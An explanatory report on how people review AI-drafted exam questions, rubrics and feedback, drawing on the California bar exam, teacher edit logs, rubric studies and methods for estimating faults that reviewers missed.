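In May 2025, the Supreme Court approved the adjusted scoring but ordered the State Bar to return to the NCBE's multiple-choice questions for the July exam. Bloomberg Tax's *California Justices Accept Bar Exam Scoring Despite AI News* (2025) reports that the court remained "concerned over the process used to draft" the February questions.

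The State Bar has since made several changes that would affect any future questions of its own:

- In June 2025, the committee in charge of the exam approved a plan to recruit 21 subject experts, three for each subject. Under the scheme in the State Bar's petition, two experts check each item and a third decides if they disagree.
- The committee also adopted written requirements for panelists, which the Supreme Court approved in December 2025.
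- Since November 2025, staff have needed the board's approval to use AI in drafting exam questions.
- The State Bar has promised professional copy-editing as the last step of review.

The auditor also recommended that the State Bar have a standard review process by December 2026 for all questions, whatever their source, with a schedule that allows time to make corrections and check them before the exam. The State Bar should also separate the jobs of contractors who work on different stages. By January 2027, it should have a policy on which changes staff must document and refer to senior leaders. The State Bar agreed with all of the recommendations but disputed some of the findings. It did not specify which ones because it was then suing the company that ran the testing platform.

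These reforms address the legal errors and late corrections better than they address the items with negative discrimination. More experts should find more legal errors in the questions, and an earlier deadline should leave time to correct them before the exam. But none of the auditor's recommendations requires the State Bar to pretest items before they count toward scores, and pretesting is probably the most reliable way to catch items with negative discrimination.

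Later developments have mostly concerned the technical failures. Candidates agreed to settle their claims against the testing company for $1.35 million, according to Law360's *$1.35M Class Deal Reached Over Botched Calif. Bar Exam*, and the company agreed to quality checks before future bar exams. Law360's *ABA Seeks Bar Exam Reform Following Tech Failures* reports that in August 2026 the American Bar Association's policymaking body called for more oversight of bar exams.

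California may never use its new review process on multiple-choice questions. The State Bar has asked the Supreme Court to adopt the NCBE's new national exam starting in July 2028, and the request was still pending in June 2026. If the court agrees and doesn't add a California section, the State Bar will stop writing these questions.

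## Whether scoring criteria can be checked by reading them

California's reviewers were at least checking questions with one right answer each. Anyone who knows the subject can answer such a question and compare the result with the key. A rubric has no key, so a reviewer can read every line and find nothing wrong, and a fault may appear only when someone tries to score an answer that the rubric's author didn't foresee. Microsoft requires teachers to approve an AI-drafted rubric before students see it, which means they approve it before anyone has used it to score students' work.

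Faults to look for in a rubric include gaps between levels, wrong weights, descriptors so vague that two markers read them differently, and separate criteria that take off points for the same mistake.

### A rubric that reads well

Suppose the disease-test item becomes an open question with the same figures: 1 percent of people have the disease, and the test is positive for 90 percent of them and 9 percent of everyone else. Students have to explain how likely it is that someone who tests positive has the disease (about 9 percent). An AI system drafts this rubric:

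| Points | Descriptor |
|---|---|
| 2 | Gives the correct probability and clearly explains why it is so low |
| 1 | Gives the correct probability, but the explanation is incomplete |
| 0 | Does not give the correct probability and shows little understanding |

The levels run in a sensible order and the wording is plain, so a teacher could easily approve it. Then two answers come in.

Ana imagines 10,000 people and finds that 90 of those with the disease test positive. She explains that most positive results come from healthy people, because there are so many more of them. But she writes 819 instead of 891 for the number of healthy people who test positive, so she gets 90 out of 909, or about 10 percent. Ben writes that the answer is 9 percent because the test is wrong about 9 percent of healthy people.

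Ana's answer fits no level. Her figure is wrong, which rules out 1 or 2 points, but she understands the problem, which rules out 0. Ben has the right figure and a weak explanation, so many markers would give him 1 point. But his figure is right only by coincidence. If one person in ten had the disease, his reasoning would still give 9 percent, while the correct answer would be about 53 percent. A strict marker could therefore score Ben above Ana, although only Ana understands the problem.

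The repaired rubric puts the method first:

| Points | Descriptor |
|---|---|
| 2 | Works out what share of all positive results come from people with the disease, and gets about 9 percent |
| 1 | Uses this method, but makes an arithmetic mistake or gives no final figure |
| 0 | Does not use this method, whatever the final figure |

Ana now gets 1 point and Ben gets 0.

A methodical reader could have found Ana's problem in advance. The figure can be right or wrong, and the explanation can be full, partial or missing. That makes six combinations, and the first rubric covers only three. Ben's answer is much harder to foresee, because the reader has to notice that a wrong line of reasoning leads to the right figure. It might be better to fix that by changing the question. If the test came out positive for 5 percent of healthy people, the correct answer would be about 15 percent, and Ben's reasoning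 would give 5 percent.

### What teachers changed

In *AI-Generated Rubric Interfaces*, Riahi, Patukale and colleagues (2026) report on workshops they ran in summer 2025 for 25 American teachers, 19 from middle schools and six from high schools. The teachers wrote a rubric for a sample programming task by hand, then generated one with MagicSchool, an AI platform for schools, and compared the two. They also used the AI rubric to assess a sample program, once with the platform's chatbot and once without.

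In a survey afterwards, teachers rated the rubrics on a five-point scale. They gave 4.1 for clear differences between performance levels and 4.0 for fit with the assignment's goals. The lowest rating, 2.75, was for how easily they could add, remove or revise criteria. Teachers complained of generic wording and language that didn't suit the grade level, and some wanted to adjust the points without regenerating the whole rubric.

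When teachers compared the AI's feedback with their own, they also found that the AI had treated an "optional" feature of the task as a main scoring criterion. A teacher could catch this mistake by reading the rubric beside the assignment, but it's much easier to notice once a student has lost points because of it.

The study includes a rubric that MagicSchool wrote for a ninth-grade task of writing a program that draws a brick wall. The rubric has six criteria with four levels each, and it reads well. One criterion covers both the pattern of alternating rows and the mortar between the bricks. Its top level requires correct rows and mortar that is "precise and adjustable", while its second-lowest level describes incorrect rows and mortar that is "irregular or fixed". A program with correct rows and mortar of a fixed thickness matches half of each description. The student would also lose points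 for the fixed mortar under a separate criterion for adjustable settings.

Some of the teachers wanted to try the tool on weaker or incorrect work before relying on it. That seems wise, since partly correct programs are most likely to fall between levels like these.

*Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in Washington state in which 19 teachers used the Colleague AI platform in 33 classrooms and students submitted 936 pieces of work. Of the 13 teachers who returned surveys, more than 60 percent said they could use the AI's rubrics, mostly after minor changes, and about a quarter hadn't tried them. Nobody reported making major changes.

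This could mean that the rubrics were good, or that people who read a rubric mostly notice small things. Tian and colleagues don't say what the minor changes were or compare scores before and after them, so we can't tell which from the pilot. Teachers did find problems once the AI scored students' work. One reported that it had scored some students out of 20 and others out of 10, although the assessment was worth 10 points. Another said that it "took points off for things not in the rubric". Reading the rubric would not have revealed either problem, because the AI wasn't following it.

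Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *iRULER*, tried to make reading a rubric more systematic. Their tool uses a language model to score a draft rubric against a rubric for rubrics, which covers how well the criteria fit the task, how distinct the levels are and how descriptive the language is. The tool explains each score and can suggest a better version.

In an experiment, 36 people, almost all of them students, each wrote two rubrics from scratch, one for advertising copy and one for public speaking. The final rubrics written with iRULER averaged 86 out of 100 for quality, compared with 80 when people saw the scores without explanations and 78 when they saw only an overall score and a general comment.

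A language model awarded these scores using the same rubric for rubrics that the tool had coached people to satisfy. A second scoring method without those criteria showed a similar gap, which makes the result more credible. But the study's human experts checked the model's scores only for essays, not for rubrics. Nobody in the experiment used the finished rubrics to mark anything either, so it's unknown whether a rubric that scores 86 leads to fairer marks than one that scores 78.

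A smaller test addressed that question more directly. Six people wrote a rubric and used it straight away on a piece of writing. One realised that the criterion for organisation also measured grammar, and decided to narrow it. Another said that using the rubric immediately "helps me spot flaws in my rubric right away".

### Scoring answers before and after an edit

The most direct way to measure an edit's effect is to score the same answers with the old and new wording. None of these three studies did that, but *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (Tang, Ambrose and Cheng, 2026) came closer. Four physics instructors wrote a rubric together, practised using it, and separately scored ten handwritten answers to an exam problem about a stone thrown from a library roof. The rubric gave up to 3 points for each of six skills, judged across the whole solution.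 The instructors then replaced it with a checklist of specific steps and scored ten more answers.

| Agreement among instructors (1 is perfect) | First rubric | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| All ten answers | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Clearly strong or weak answers | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Middling answers | 0.28 | 0.89 |

The checklist may not explain all of the rise from 0.28 to 0.89, because the first round had only three middling answers and the second round used different students' work. The statistic, an intraclass correlation, also exaggerates the instructors' disagreement about middling answers. It measures disagreement relative to the differences between answers, so it drops when the answers have similar totals. In points, the four scores for a middling answer had an average standard deviation of about 2.1, compared with 1.5 for the other seven answers, so the instructors disagreed only somewhat more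 about middling work.

Even so, these instructors gave one answer scores ranging from 9 to 14 out of 18 after writing the rubric themselves and practising with it. Several MagicSchool teachers also said the middle levels were the hardest to tell apart when writing a rubric. A teacher who has only read an AI's rubric probably won't apply it more consistently than these instructors applied theirs.

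Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RubricWorld*, did score the same answers before and after each edit, though with AI graders instead of teachers. They look at each boundary between neighbouring scores, such as 3 and 4, and check whether the AI puts an answer on the same side as the human score. They then calculate two rates for every edit:

correction rate = wrong decisions that the edit fixes / all decisions that were wrong before

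degradation rate = right decisions that the edit spoils / all decisions that were right before

If an edit corrects 6 of 20 wrong decisions and makes 2 of 80 right ones wrong, the rates are 30 percent and 2.5 percent. A single accuracy figure would show only the net gain of four right decisions and hide the two new errors.

In one example with student essays, Pu and colleagues made the same edit to two versions of a rubric that were almost equally accurate. The edit corrected the scores of 41 essays and spoiled 10 with one version, but corrected 7 and spoiled 23 with the other. They don't show how common such reversals are, and human markers may be less sensitive to wording. But if the effect of an edit depends on the rest of the rubric, a reviewer who reads only the changed line can't tell whether it's an improvement. *Rubricon* (2026) describes a similar approach, which refines AI-written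 rubrics based on how drafts score example responses, not just on a model's own critique.

The effect of an edit also depends on the scorer. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) added context and three sample essays to a rubric. For word choice in one set of essays, GPT-4o's agreement with human scorers rose from 0.45 to 0.55, while that of another model, Llama 3.1, fell from 0.55 to 0.51. A score of 1 would mean identical rankings. A school that changes its AI grader should therefore test its rubrics again.

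The choice of examples may also matter. Huynh and colleagues used a strong, a middling and a weak essay. Tang and colleagues gave GPT-4o only one example, an answer with full marks. When they counted GPT-4o as a fifth marker, agreement on middling answers almost disappeared. That result comes from a handful of answers, but it's a reason to include partly correct work among a rubric's examples.

Clearer wording can also make scores more consistent without making them more accurate. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a model rewrite the parts of a rubric on which five AI judges disagreed most. On news summaries, the new wording made the judges agree more with each other but no more with human experts. On medical conversations and everyday dialogue, it didn't clearly improve either kind of agreement. None of this was student work, but the same could easily happen in an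 exam. If the disease-test rubric gave a point for using the term "base rate", markers would agree almost perfectly, but a student who had only memorised the term would get the point.

### Criteria drift

Some rubrics change during marking because the marker's own standards change. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues named this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They watched nine people who build software with language models grade a model's output as good or bad. The model's task was to pick out the names of people, companies and other things in 100 tweets.

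Some participants added a criterion when they met a new kind of bad output, and some reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two of these first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to accept outputs in which most entries were proper nouns. Several participants realised they needed to change earlier grades. One instead twice marked an output as bad, without believing that it was, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

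Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can settle all the criteria before judging any outputs. That is a strong claim to base on nine software practitioners who worked mostly on one task and were not marking exams. Later work is consistent with it but also limited. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports that people again refined and added criteria after seeing outputs. Bai and colleagues' six participants revised and reapplied their rubrics an average of 1.9 more times. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) treats revision as part of normal practice, in which markers try a rubric on sample answers, revise it when unexpected answers appear, and audit the final scores. None of these sources measures how many exam scores change because of criteria drift.

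*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* also questions whether all of this is real drift, since people may just be reacting to the particular outputs in front of them. A teacher who rewrites a rubric after ten unusual answers might end up with one that suits those ten but works badly for everyone else. One safeguard is to test the new wording on answers that played no part in the change. Pu and colleagues' method includes this test and accepts an edit only if it also works on the fresh answers.

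### When the rubric changes after 40 scripts

Suppose a teacher has marked 40 of 100 students' answers with the original disease-test rubric before reaching Ana's. The teacher then corrects the wording and marks the rest. Among the first 40 students, four made arithmetic slips like Ana's and got 0, and three reasoned like Ben and got 1. Under the new wording, the four would each gain a point and the three would each lose one. Seven students therefore have the wrong score, but nobody would notice this from the average for the 40, which would rise by only 0.025 points.

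A version history shows when the wording changed. If the marking software also stores the rubric version with each score, a search will list the 40 scripts that need another look. Dates alone are less reliable, because a marker may keep using a printed copy of the old rubric. If the teacher also noted in the record that the old levels had no place for a sound method with a wrong figure, whoever re-marks the scripts will know what to look for.

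In this case, even the scripts with full marks need checking, because under the old wording a student could have earned 2 points by giving the right figure and explaining that the disease is rare, without showing any method. Without the record, a student in the first 40 and one in the last 60 could write the same answer and get different scores, and neither the students nor the teacher would know why.

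The teacher could avoid re-marking by keeping the old rubric until the end. All 100 students would then be marked by the same rules, but students like Ana would still not fit any level.

Trying the rubric on a sample of scripts before marking begins is a better way to reduce the problem. One of Shankar and colleagues' participants thought the software should make everyone look at 20 examples first. That would catch the common unforeseen answers but not all the rare ones. If five students in a class of 100 gave the same unforeseen answer, a random sample of 20 scripts would miss all five about one time in three.

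Rubric tools don't always keep the history that re-marking requires. iRULER tracks changes to a user's essay, but when the user accepts a suggested rubric, the new rubric replaces the old one without tracked changes, because the designers wanted to keep the screen simple. Riahi and colleagues recommend better editing and versioning in future tools. Versioning would help the teachers who had to regenerate a whole rubric to change its points, because they could compare it with the previous version to see whether any descriptors had also changed.

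A version history can't reveal drift when the marker reads a criterion differently but its wording stays the same, because it would show one unchanged rubric for all 100 scripts. To detect this drift, the teacher could re-mark a few of the earliest scripts at the end, without looking at the original scores, and check whether the new scores match.

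## What edit logs reveal about the AI system and about its reviewers

So far, version histories have mostly been used to trace one item or rubric at a time. A department that keeps edit logs for hundreds of drafts can also look for patterns, such as a recurring fault or a reviewer who never changes anything. Of the two most informative published logs, one covers AI-written feedback on students' answers and the other covers AI-written tutoring messages. Neither contains exam items or answer keys, so the logs show how teachers treat AI drafts in general but not how often teachers miss a wrong key.

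### Two logs of teachers at work

The feedback log comes from Tutoria, a platform that works with Moodle and Google Classroom. A teacher tags a student's short answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect, and a language model uses the tag to draft feedback. The teacher can send the draft as it is, edit it or rewrite it. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,349 drafts with the messages that 117 teachers sent.

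The tutoring log comes from the chat trial in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*. When pupils at five British secondary schools got a maths question wrong, LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, drafted messages to them. Seventeen qualified teachers supervised it and were told to revise each draft until they would be happy to send it themselves.

| | Tutoria | LearnLM trial |
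|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 1,349 | 3,617 |
| Sent unchanged | 1,050 (77.8%) | 2,691 (74.4%) |
| Edited or rewritten | 299 (22.2%) | 926 (25.6%) |
| Typical change | From 48 words to 41, on average | 59 characters (median) |

The two rates are close, but individual teachers varied widely around Tutoria's average. Fifty-seven of the 117 never edited a draft, while the top tenth revised about two-thirds of theirs. Some of the 57 may have seen very few drafts. Teachers reviewed 11.5 drafts each on average, but the standard deviation was 39.6, so a few teachers probably reviewed a great many and others only a handful. A teacher who edits 22 percent of drafts in the long run has a 47 percent chance of leaving the first three unedited.

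Tutoria's teachers had also judged each student's answer before they saw the draft, and the draft followed their verdict. An exam reviewer who sees an item with the key already marked has made no such judgment beforehand, so the same rate of acceptance without changes would be more worrying in an item bank.

When teachers using Tutoria edited a draft, they usually shortened it. The drafts they edited were originally longer than the ones they left alone (48 words versus 42) and more often contained explanations or advice on strategy rather than a plain correction. Borchers and colleagues point out that shorter feedback is easier to take in, but that a cut can also remove an explanation the student needed. The log therefore can't show whether the shorter version was better.

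Some edits had little to do with the quality of the draft. One teacher added a warning about possible plagiarism, which the model could not have detected, and another replaced English feedback with Portuguese. Counting every edit as an AI error would exaggerate the number of errors.

The LearnLM team sorted the tutors' edits by their apparent purpose:

| Main reason for the edit | Share of edits |
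|---|---|
| Pacing, usually to let a pupil move on | 44.3% |
| Factual or contextual clarity | 33.6% |
| Tone or persona | 19.5% |

The tutors hadn't recorded these reasons at the time. Another AI model proposed categories from the before-and-after texts, researchers refined them, and two tutors checked the category assigned to each pair. This is a sensible way to supply the missing reasons, but some may be guesses. A tutor might have cut a question because it seemed confusing, or just because other pupils were waiting.

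Borchers and colleagues also tested whether software could predict from a draft's text alone whether a teacher would revise it. They measured performance with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the software scores a randomly chosen revised draft higher than a randomly chosen unrevised one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The best program reached 0.75 on teachers whose drafts it hadn't seen in training, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.54 to 0.77.

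The lower end of that interval is barely better than guessing. The programs had neither the student's answer nor any information about the teacher. Half the teachers never edited and a few edited most of what they saw, so the teacher's identity might have been as useful as the text of the draft.

### Faults that come from the system

If reviewers keep making the same edit, the cause is probably in the prompt, the model or some other part of the system. The LearnLM tutors often stepped in because the model kept questioning pupils who already had the right answer. The trial's published prompt partly explains this, since its instructions were to offer such pupils a return to the lesson or to "dig deeper" in case they were guessing. Tutors also kept deleting emojis, and the prompt called for "a creative variety of emojis". Changing two lines of the prompt might have saved the tutors a lot of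 editing.

A third log, from *Shiksha Copilot* (Varuvel Dennison et al., 2025), is closer to exam items because it covers AI-written lesson plans that include multiple-choice questions. The plans were for public schools in the Indian state of Karnataka, and experienced teachers and student teachers, called curators, checked each one before other teachers could use it. Curators changed only 314 of 7,744 blocks of English text (4.1 percent), and about 70 percent of those changes affected only formatting.

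The remaining edits often concerned multiple-choice questions with inaccurate answer options. Mathematics curators repeatedly reported two problems, incorrect options and duplicate ones, and the edit log showed the same pattern. Duplicates are easy to catch because a program can compare the four options in every new draft before anyone reads it. Incorrect options are harder to find, but the developers now know to check the answer options.

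The log also showed that the translation step was failing. The system translated finished English plans into Kannada, the state's main language, and curators edited 94.4 percent of the translated blocks. The teaching content was mostly sound, but the translations were too literal or used the wrong term, for example for "multiplication". Only 26 of the 991 plans were in Kannada, so a single edit rate for the whole project would have hidden the problem.

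Differences between subjects are harder to interpret. Curators changed 0.82 percent of blocks in social science and 6.16 percent in English, but Varuvel Dennison et al. describe the English edits as largely subjective, while the mathematics edits often corrected errors. Individual curators' edit rates ranged from 0 to 16.67 percent, and the variance between curators was nearly four times the variance between subjects. The high rate in English could therefore reflect a curator who edits heavily rather than weaker AI output. The pathology study described earlier had the same problem, since different people reviewed different subjects.

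A log can also show whether a new model's drafts need less correction than the old one's, but only if it records which model wrote each draft and someone analyses each model's drafts separately. Tutoria started with GPT-4 and later switched to DeepSeek-V3. Borchers and colleagues pooled the drafts from both models because they were studying teachers, so their analysis can't show which model's drafts needed more correction.

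The overall edit rate of 22 percent doesn't show whether GPT-4 or DeepSeek-V3 wrote better drafts. The rate would be the same if teachers had edited 180 of 600 GPT-4 drafts (30 percent) and 119 of 749 DeepSeek-V3 drafts (16 percent), or if they had edited both models' drafts equally often. Separate rates wouldn't be enough either if different teachers had used each model. For a fair comparison, the same reviewers would have to receive drafts from both models in random order, without knowing which model wrote each one.

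*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used audit logs from a New York health system to track how 75 health professionals used AI-drafted replies to patients. They used 12 percent of the drafts at first and 20 percent after the prompts had improved. The better prompts are a plausible cause of the increase, but staff may also have become used to the tool over the same months.

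### Faults that no single draft contains

Some faults are visible only when questions are compared with each other. A reviewer who reads one question alone would be right to approve it if it is accurate, clear and at the right level, but it can still be a problem because the bank already has three others like it.

Duplicates are the simplest case. Only 834 of Tutoria's 1,349 drafts were distinct. Repetition may be harmless there, since many students give similar answers and several teachers may have received the same draft. In an exam, two versions of one question give the same knowledge double weight, and the wording of one can give away the answer to the other. The Hong Kong reviewers found that 14 of 100 AI questions covered the same disease as another question, but they had only 100 to compare.

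A bank of 1,000 items contains 499,500 pairs. If ten colleagues each read a separate batch of 100, only about 10 percent of those pairs have both items in the same batch, and nobody sees both items in the other 90 percent. Dividing the work makes the reading manageable but makes duplicates harder to notice, so software has to compare items across batches.

The position of the correct answer can also follow a pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) had ten language models write four-option multiple-choice questions. Llama models tended to put the correct answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C. Almost all ten models underused D. *Is This Collection Worth My LLM's Time?* (2025) found that GPT-4o, an older model, put the correct answer at B or C about 80 percent of the time.

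If those 80 percent are split evenly between B and C, a student who always chooses B gets 40 percent of the questions right without reading them, compared with 25 percent when the positions are balanced. On a 20-question quiz, that is eight correct answers instead of five. A reviewer can't detect this pattern from a single item with its key at B. But if 16 or more of the 20 keys are at B or C, the department should suspect a pattern, because balanced random positions would produce this only about six times in a thousand.

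Tang, Duan and Cai tried asking the models to balance the positions of the correct answers. This helped, especially with models built for step-by-step reasoning, but smaller models still struggled. Having software shuffle the options after drafting is more reliable, provided that it also updates the key. Otherwise, there would be wrong keys throughout the bank. Shuffling spoils items like the disease-test one, where the options are numbers in increasing order. For those, the writer can vary the correct answer's position by changing how many distractors are above and below it.

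Sameness is the hardest of these faults to see, because the items may still differ in their names, numbers and stories. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written maths problems with 1,477 human-written ones from an American curriculum. These were practice problems, not exam items. Three AI judges checked whether each problem was understandable, solvable and relevant to its unit, and the researchers settled disagreements by hand.

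The AI problems did very well when checked individually. GPT-5.2's were solvable 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 98.3 percent for the human-written ones. But the AI problems were much more alike. Tan and colleagues compared pairs of problems within each unit, using software that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. Similarity averaged 0.65 for GPT-5.2 and 0.35 for the human authors, where 1 means identical.

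The researchers also classified what each problem asked students to do. "Solve 3x + 5 = 20 for x" is a computing task. An analysing task might show a student's claim that 4(x + 3) = 4x + 3 and ask for the mistake. Computing tasks made up 49 percent of the human-written problems but 81 percent of those from the six AI models. Fewer than 1 percent of the AI problems asked students to analyse someone's reasoning.

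Asking for variety reduced the share of computing tasks to 64 percent. Much of the added variety was superficial, such as a wider range of numbers, and tasks that called for analysis remained just as rare. Training smaller models on the human-written problems didn't broaden the range of tasks much either.

Another AI model assigned these categories, and it agreed with people on 88 percent of a sample, so the shares are approximate. The human-written problems came from a carefully designed curriculum, and a busy teacher might write a less varied set. Some exams should consist mostly of computation. But an exam meant to test reasoning could end up testing mostly calculation, even if reviewers correctly approved every question.

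Someone therefore has to review the whole set of questions as well as each one. If the log stores each question's topic, type of task and the position of its correct answer, the reviewer can compare the totals with the exam plan in a few minutes. The reviewer also needs the authority to reject a good question because there are already too many like it.

### Good or unread

Logs are much less informative about drafts that nobody changed. The reviewer may have worked through the draft and found nothing wrong, or approved it without reading it properly because of automation bias or lack of time. Borchers and colleagues warn that acceptance isn't the same as agreement or trust.

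Reviewers who accept the same share of AI drafts unchanged can detect faults at very different rates, as the earlier example of two teachers showed. The AI systems can also differ even when that share is the same. In a hypothetical example, two departments each review 1,000 AI drafts and, for simplicity, reviewers change a draft only when they notice a fault.

| | Better AI, careful reviewers | Worse AI, hurried reviewers |
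|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts | 125 | 400 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 25% |
| Drafts changed | 100 | 100 |
| Unchanged acceptance rate | 90% | 90% |
| Faulty drafts approved | 25 | 300 |

Both logs show 100 edits and 900 approvals, but one department has approved 12 times as many faulty drafts as the other. The arithmetic behind this is

share of drafts changed = fault rate × detection rate

An edit log shows only the edit rate, which depends on both how many mistakes the AI makes and how many the reviewers catch. If a department's edit rate falls from 10 percent to 5 percent after a model update, the department can't tell whether the new model makes half as many mistakes or its reviewers now catch half as many. Reviewers also make some edits for taste, which adds another unknown.

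The LearnLM trial's figure for factual errors has this weakness. The team reports five errors in 3,617 drafts, or 0.1 percent, but says it found them when it reviewed the drafts that tutors had edited or rewritten. That review would have missed any error in the 2,691 unchanged drafts. The 0.1 percent is right only if the tutors caught every error, and the log can't show whether they did. The tutors were expert teachers with a clear instruction, so the true figure may well be low.

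One of the five errors was serious but took only a one-character edit to correct. The draft gave 2 as a pupil's answer for the highest common factor of 6 and 9, and the tutor changed the 2 to a 3. Deleting an emoji has the same edit distance.

An experiment with doctors suggests that even professionals may leave drafts unread or half-read. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes how Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies; four of the drafts contained errors. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, the physicians sent 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts without edits, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal adequately with the errors.

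Those figures imply that reviewers can edit a draft without correcting its error. Seven to nine physicians sent a faulty draft untouched and at least 13 left the error in place, so at least four changed something else and missed the error. The study was small, and answering patients differs from reviewing exam questions. But a teacher who improves the wording of the disease-test item and leaves C as the key makes the same kind of mistake.

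A draft can also look unchanged because teachers changed it outside the platform. Teachers in Karnataka made 5,542 lesson plans of their own from ones that curators had approved, and the platform recorded changes to only 85, or 1.5 percent. In interviews, teachers said that they adapted the plans all the time, but mostly in their heads or with materials from other sources. Similarly, if a teacher pastes an exam question into a document and corrects the answer key there, the correction doesn't appear in the log and the next teacher gets the faulty version from the question bank.

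### Estimating the faults that nobody flagged

To separate the fault rate from the detection rate, a department needs more information, which it can get by planting items with known faults among the real drafts. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted faults, their detection rate is about 60 percent. If they also flag 30 real faults, and they catch real faults at the same rate as planted ones, there are about 30 / 0.6 = 50 real faults, and about 20 are still in the bank.

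The same method would distinguish the two invented departments. The careful reviewers would catch about 16 of 20 planted faults, or 80%, and the hurried ones about five, or 25%. Dividing 100 edits by these rates gives 125 faulty drafts for the careful department and 400 for the hurried one.

Twenty planted faults give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. With 12 caught, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 36 to 81 percent, which puts the number of real faults between 37 and 83. More planted faults would narrow the range but take more of the reviewers' time. At four minutes per item, 20 of them take each reviewer 80 minutes.

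A bigger risk is that the planted faults are easier to spot than the real ones. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people caught 82 percent of garbled figures but only 31 percent of errors that took knowledge of the rules to spot. Suppose a department planted only garbled figures, while its real faults were mostly conceptual. From its 30 flagged faults, it would estimate a total of about 37, when the true number was closer to 97. It is safer to plant several kinds of fault and calculate a separate detection rate for each.

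Version histories are a good source of realistic faults to plant. The disease-test item with C as its key was a real draft (within our example), and it could go back into the review queue for colleagues who haven't seen it. But the history mostly contains faults that somebody noticed, which are probably easier to spot than average. Faults discovered only through students' answers would make a harder test. The estimate also assumes that reviewers can't tell which items were planted and that the 30 flagged items are faulty, which someone has to confirm.

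British exam boards already use a similar method to check marking. Senior examiners choose some student answers and agree on the right mark for each. As *Marking consistency metrics* (2016) explains, the boards then slip these "seeds" into an examiner's work at times the examiner doesn't know. An examiner whose marks are too far off may get guidance or retraining, or have to stop marking. Most boards use seeds when examiners mark on screen, according to *How GCSE and A Level marking works*, the government's guide to the main school exams. This suggests that educators can accept hidden checks as a normal part of the job, though it doesn't prove that planted faults would work for item review.

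Just as seeds don't count towards a student's grade, planted faults should never reach an exam. The software should mark them in a field that reviewers can't see and block them whatever the reviewer decides. Otherwise, a wrong key planted to test reviewers could end up in a real exam.

Another way to estimate the missing faults is to have two people review the same items separately. Suppose one finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The person who found 20 therefore caught 10 of the other's 15, or two-thirds. If that reviewer also caught two-thirds of all the faults, the total is 20 / (2/3) = 30. In general,

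estimated total = (faults A found × faults B found) / faults both found

Together, the two reviewers found 25 different faults, so about five of the estimated 30 remain. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It requires two full readings but no planted faults, and small changes in the overlap can change the estimate considerably. With 12 faults in common, the estimated total would be 25, and with eight it would be about 38.

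The calculation assumes that the two reviewers work independently and that all the faults are about equally easy for each to find. But both will tend to notice the obvious ones. Suppose the bank also contains 30 wrong keys that anyone who confuses the two probabilities in the disease-test item would miss, and both reviewers confuse them. The reviewers would still find 20 and 15 faults, with 10 in common, and the estimate would still be 30, but the bank would contain 60 faults. The estimate is too low when reviewers miss the same faults for the same reason. Contact between the reviewers also lowers it, because a reviewer who has seen the other's comments will find many of the same faults.

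Reviewers who look for different things push the estimate in the other direction. On the California bar exam, the expert had legal doubts about six items and the statistical analysis flagged 17 others. With no items in common, the formula divides by zero. The expert review and the statistical analysis tested for different kinds of fault, so their overlap can't be used to estimate how many faults either of them missed.

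An edit log makes both methods more trustworthy because it can show whether each reviewer finished before seeing the other's comments, and which version of the item each of them read. Without the log, if one reviewer corrected the answer key before the other opened the item, the software would count the second reviewer as having missed a fault that was already fixed.

### How long reviewers spend on each item

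Review software can also record how long an item stays open, as Duolingo's does. The disease-test item takes about a minute to solve, so a reviewer who approves it after six seconds almost certainly didn't solve it on screen, though they may have already worked through a printed copy. A long open time is even weaker evidence, because a reviewer can leave an item open while doing something else.

Even accurately recorded times are ambiguous. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* reports that when 122 physicians got access to AI-drafted replies, they spent more time reading messages and about as much time as before writing replies, and their replies became longer. The extra reading time may have come from careful checking or just from having more text on the screen.

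Session times are even harder to interpret when people handle several tasks at once. After the LearnLM trial, its team ran an informal simulation in which six tutors took on as many chats as they could. Chats lasted 5.1 minutes with AI drafts and 3.9 minutes without them. But tutors could manage 3.5 chats at once with the drafts and 2.3 without, so each chat took up less of a tutor's time, about 87 seconds instead of 102. Judging by logged session lengths alone, the AI would seem to have slowed the tutors down.

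Average review time can also be misleading. Suppose two reviewers each take 400 minutes over 100 items, an average of four minutes per item. One spends four minutes on every item, while the other approves 98 items in ten seconds each and leaves the last two open for more than three hours apiece. A department would learn more from the median, or from the share of approvals that took less time than a colleague needs to solve the question.

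Sometimes the data cover only part of the work. *Quality of marking*, a British guide to the data that exam boards submit, requires a date and time only for the first mark on each answer. Those records could show how fast the first examiner worked, but not whether the supervisor who checked the marking had rushed.

Reviewers who know they are being timed can easily inflate their review times. If a department requires at least 60 seconds per item, a teacher can open 20 items in separate tabs, wait a minute and approve them all. The log will record 20 minutes of review. Software could count only the tab in use, but the teacher could look at a phone while each item is open. Tracking mouse or eye movements would be far more intrusive and still wouldn't show whether the teacher was solving the problem. It is unknown how often exam reviewers do this, but the temptation will be strongest where managers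 use review times to judge staff.

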